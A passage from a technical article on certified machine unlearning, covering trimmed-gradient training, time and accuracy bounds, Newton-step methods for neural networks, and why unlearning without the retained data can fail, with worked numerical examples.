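The number of steps grows with the logarithm of the distance, so an outlier a hundred times further away adds only 44 steps. A developer can also check which starting point has the lower loss on the retain set and use that one, since the guarantee depends only on where the optimisation ends. This check takes one extra pass through the data. In the worst case, unlearning saves no computation, but with this check it need not take much more than retraining.

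Mean estimation also doesn't need slow optimisation. Subtracting the outlier from the total and dividing by 999 gives the new mean exactly, and gradient descent with the standard step size finds it in one step. The example proves that the optimum can move arbitrarily far, but Allouah and colleagues base their claim about time on known lower bounds for gradient methods. Those bounds concern harder losses that curve much more steeply in some directions than in others.

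### Training with trimmed gradients

The remedy is to stop outliers from moving the model far during training. Ordinary gradient descent averages the gradients of all examples. Allouah and colleagues replace this average with a trimmed mean. For each weight, they sort the n gradients, discard the f largest and the f smallest, and average the rest. Unlearning then proceeds as before, by optimising on the retain set and adding noise.

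For the five values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1,000, the ordinary mean is 202 and the trimmed mean with f = 1 is 3. Without the outlier, the mean is 2.5. Training with the trimmed mean leaves the model 0.5 from that value, instead of 199.5 with the ordinary mean.

The theorem for this method has the following conditions.

- The loss on every example is strongly convex and smooth, which means that its curvature in every direction lies between two positive constants, μ and L.
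- The retain set is a random sample from the task's distribution.
- The forget set makes up at most one third of the data, and also at most a fraction 12μ/(5(L − μ)) of it.

Under these conditions, the unlearning time is at most proportional to

n · d · log( 1 + (d / (αε)) · (f/n) · E )

E is the average squared length of the retained examples' gradients at the retain set's optimum. It is zero if the model fits every retained example perfectly, and large if the retained data are noisy. The worst case depends on the forget set only through its size, so it is the same whether an outlier is a hundred units away or a million.

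The last condition is often much stricter than a limit of one third. If L is ten times μ, the limit is about 27% of the data, and if L is a hundred times μ, it is 2.4%. Even these limits look too high. One step of the proof requires a certain quantity to be at most ½. This quantity grows with the forget set's share of the data, and at a share of one third it is 12. As written, the step works only up to a share of about 7%, even when L equals μ.

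Allouah and colleagues tested both methods on linear regression with 100 features and 1,000 training examples. They used forget sets of 1, 100 or 450 examples and made them out-of-distribution by adding 1,000 to their labels. The basic method needed up to ten times as many unlearning steps as the one with trimmed training, and the gap was widest for large forget sets. The results were similar on California Housing, a dataset of house prices by district, with 16,512 training examples.

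The largest forget set is 45% of the data, so the theorem does not cover it even with the limit as stated. Trimming cannot go much beyond 45%, because discarding half of the gradients from each end would leave none. The experiment also compares the two methods only with each other, so it shows that trimmed training gives a better starting point, but not that the basic method was slower than retraining.

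Developers who use a trimmed mean have to decide how much to trim before they know how many outliers there are. The trimmed mean also cannot distinguish a foreign example from a rare but useful one, and Feldman and Zhang's results suggest that image datasets contain many useful rare examples. For the CIFAR-10 network in the Forsaken experiments, trimming would require comparing 50,000 separate gradients of 14.77 million numbers each at every step, while ordinary training needs only averages.

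Removing only some of the outliers can make a model much worse. Suppose the data are 1, 2, 3, 4 and two outliers of 1,000, and the developer trims two values from each end. The trained model is the mean of the remaining values, 3.5, which is close to the good values' mean of 2.5. The developer then finds and removes one outlier, and the algorithm optimises on the other five values without trimming, which gives 202. The untraining has succeeded, because this matches ordinary retraining on the remaining data, but the model is far worse than before. A developer who suspects that some outliers are still undiscovered would do better to keep trimming during removal, though the theorem does not cover that version.

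### When one example has limited pull

An outlier can move the optimum without limit only if its gradient can grow without limit. This can happen with squared error, because the gradient is proportional to the error. For the same input, a label that is off by 1,000 produces a gradient a thousand times as large as a label that is off by 1.

Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label. Its gradient with respect to a class's score is the difference between the predicted probability and the target, which is never more than 1 in size. In a linear classifier with inputs of limited size, an image of a skirt labelled "bird" therefore produces a gradient only a little larger than that of a bird image that is hard to classify.

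If no gradient is longer than R, removing f examples moves the optimum by at most 2Rf/(μn). With R = 1, μ = 0.01 and 50,000 training examples, removing one example can move it by at most 0.004, and removing 200 can move it by at most 0.8. The basic algorithm then needs no trimming to keep removal practical. Allouah and colleagues consider the assumption of bounded gradients restrictive because it excludes ordinary least-squares regression and because R can grow with the size of the model. However, for the kinds of foreign data in most unlearning experiments, it is more realistic than assuming a point 10,000 units away.

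For losses with bounded gradients, Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, worked out how accurate any unlearning method can be. They consider ordinary data from which an adversary picks the deletions. Apart from factors that depend on the loss, the lowest error that a method can guarantee is

1/n + (f/n)² · e^(−2ε/(d+2))

Retraining achieves an error of 1/n + (f/n)², where f is the number of examples removed. The first term is the error from having only n examples, and the second is the error that unlearning adds. With 10,000 examples, the two terms are equal when 100 are removed. When 1,000 are removed, the second term is a hundred times larger than the first.

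The exponential factor limits how much accuracy any method could gain over retraining, and that gain is tiny under any meaningful guarantee. For a model with 1,000 weights and ε = 10, the factor lowers the second term by 2%. Halving the term would take an ε of about 347, which allows an outcome to be e³⁴⁷ times more likely under one procedure than the other. Under a meaningful guarantee, unlearning can therefore save time compared with retraining, but it cannot produce a noticeably more accurate model. Regehr and colleagues add that starting from the old weights gives only a logarithmic speedup. They also found an error in Allouah and colleagues' proof for the in-distribution objective, but correcting it changes only numerical constants.

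In some certified methods, removing a point can take a lot of computation even if the point has limited influence on the model. These methods make a fast approximate update, keep a running bound on the accumulated error, and retrain from scratch when the bound gets too large. For linear models, the fast update can be about a thousand times faster than retraining. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2021), in *Hard to Forget*, showed that an attacker can contribute slightly altered data and later request its deletion, which triggers full retraining more often and cancels much of the speedup. The altered data need not look like outliers. Allouah and colleagues describe their theorem on trimmed training as the first theoretical guarantee against such attacks.

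### Certified methods beyond convex losses

Strong convexity ensures a single optimum, which both the unlearned and the retrained model approach. The basic algorithm needs only that single optimum, so its guarantee extends to some non-convex problems, such as principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. A neural network can have many optima, and two training runs may end far apart even on the same data.

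Several certified methods for neural networks use a Newton step, which takes the curvature of the loss into account to jump directly to where the retain set's optimum should be. The developers then bound the distance Δ between the landing point and the true optimum, and add noise with standard deviation

σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise on every weight is about 4.8 times Δ. Guo and Cao (2026), in *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*, point out that when deletion requests concentrate on one group or topic, the optimum moves further, the jump becomes less accurate and Δ grows. With this type of method, unusual forget sets therefore reduce the model's accuracy instead of making deletion slower.

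Guo and Cao replace the single jump with a series of short steps, each within a region where the curvature estimate should be reliable. If the loss falls by much less than predicted, the method rejects the step and shrinks the region. They tested this by deleting biased sets of examples from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. The table shows how far the unlearned models fell below retrained ones in F1 score, which here equals accuracy.

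| Method | MNIST, points | CIFAR-10, points |
|---|---|---|
| Single Newton step | 4.18 | 9.28 |
| Short steps | 1.37 | 3.15 |

Part of the CIFAR-10 difference may come from the retrained models, whose scores differed by 1.6 points between the two rows. The forget sets contained ordinary pictures in unusual proportions, so the results do not show how the method handles pictures that do not belong to the task. The certificate also assumes that an added penalty on large weights makes the loss convex at every point the steps reach.

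Earlier certified methods for non-convex losses generally assumed a smooth loss and a particular training algorithm. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) removes both requirements, so more models can be certified. However, certifying that a model is close to a retrained one does not by itself limit the time needed to restore accuracy. Trimmed training limits the time for removing arbitrary outliers when the loss is strongly convex, but no certified method for neural networks appears to do so.

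There is some evidence, without a certified guarantee, that limiting gradients also helps in neural networks. Liu, Wu and colleagues removed 587 outliers from a training set of 58,606 pictures of house numbers. Their influence-based method beat its competitors by a wider margin than it did when removing random examples, which they attribute to the part of the method that restricts gradients.

### Unlearning without the retain set

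All the guarantees above are for methods that can use the retain set. The earlier threshold example from Radić and colleagues shows that a method without access to it cannot always match retraining. That example is a special case of a broader theorem.

Suppose N datasets produce the same trained model, but retraining after deleting the same examples from each would produce N models that are far apart. A method that receives only the trained model and the forget set gets identical input in all N cases, so its output distribution is the same in each. That distribution cannot be concentrated near all N retrained models, so ε must be at least roughly log N. The theorem also requires the method to leave a model nearly unchanged when there is nothing to remove. Otherwise, a method could satisfy the guarantee by always returning the same useless model.

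A hard-margin support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible gap. After a single deletion, the retrained models can be arbitrarily far apart, so no finite ε holds for every dataset.

Robust training does not solve this problem. The median is a standard robust estimate because it does not depend on how far away an outlier lies. The datasets {0, 0, 10} and {−10, 0, 0} both have median 0. Deleting one 0 from each leaves medians of 5 and −5, so a developer who has only the original median cannot tell which new median is right. Similarly, trimmed training speeds up removal only for developers who still have the retain set.

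Strong convexity doesn't solve the problem either. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, satisfies Allouah and colleagues' conditions on the loss when the inputs are bounded. Suppose it fits one coefficient per category, equal to the sum of the category's labels divided by one more than its number of examples. A category with one label of +1 and one of −1 gets a coefficient of 0, and so does a category with three of each. After one +1 is deleted, the correct coefficients are −1/2 for the first category and −1/6 for the second. A method that uses only the 0 and the deleted example cannot distinguish the two cases.

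For forget-only unlearning to work for every request, the trained model must therefore contain more information than ordinary training leaves in it. Radić and colleagues calculate how much is needed in hard cases for two types of model. One is a threshold classifier with 1,000 training examples and a million possible threshold positions. In its hard case, the ordinary model carries about 10 bits of information about its training data, but supporting near-exact removal of up to 100 examples requires about 1,000 bits. In the hard case for ridge regression, the ordinary coefficients are all zero and carry no information, while the amount needed grows in proportion to the number of training examples.

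These are worst cases over datasets and requests. Radić and colleagues note that forget-only methods can still succeed when the model is stable around the deleted examples, or when other data can replace the retain set. Developers can also plan for deletion when they train the model. In the ridge example, if they store the number of examples and the sum of the labels for each category, they can remove any example exactly, however unusual its label.
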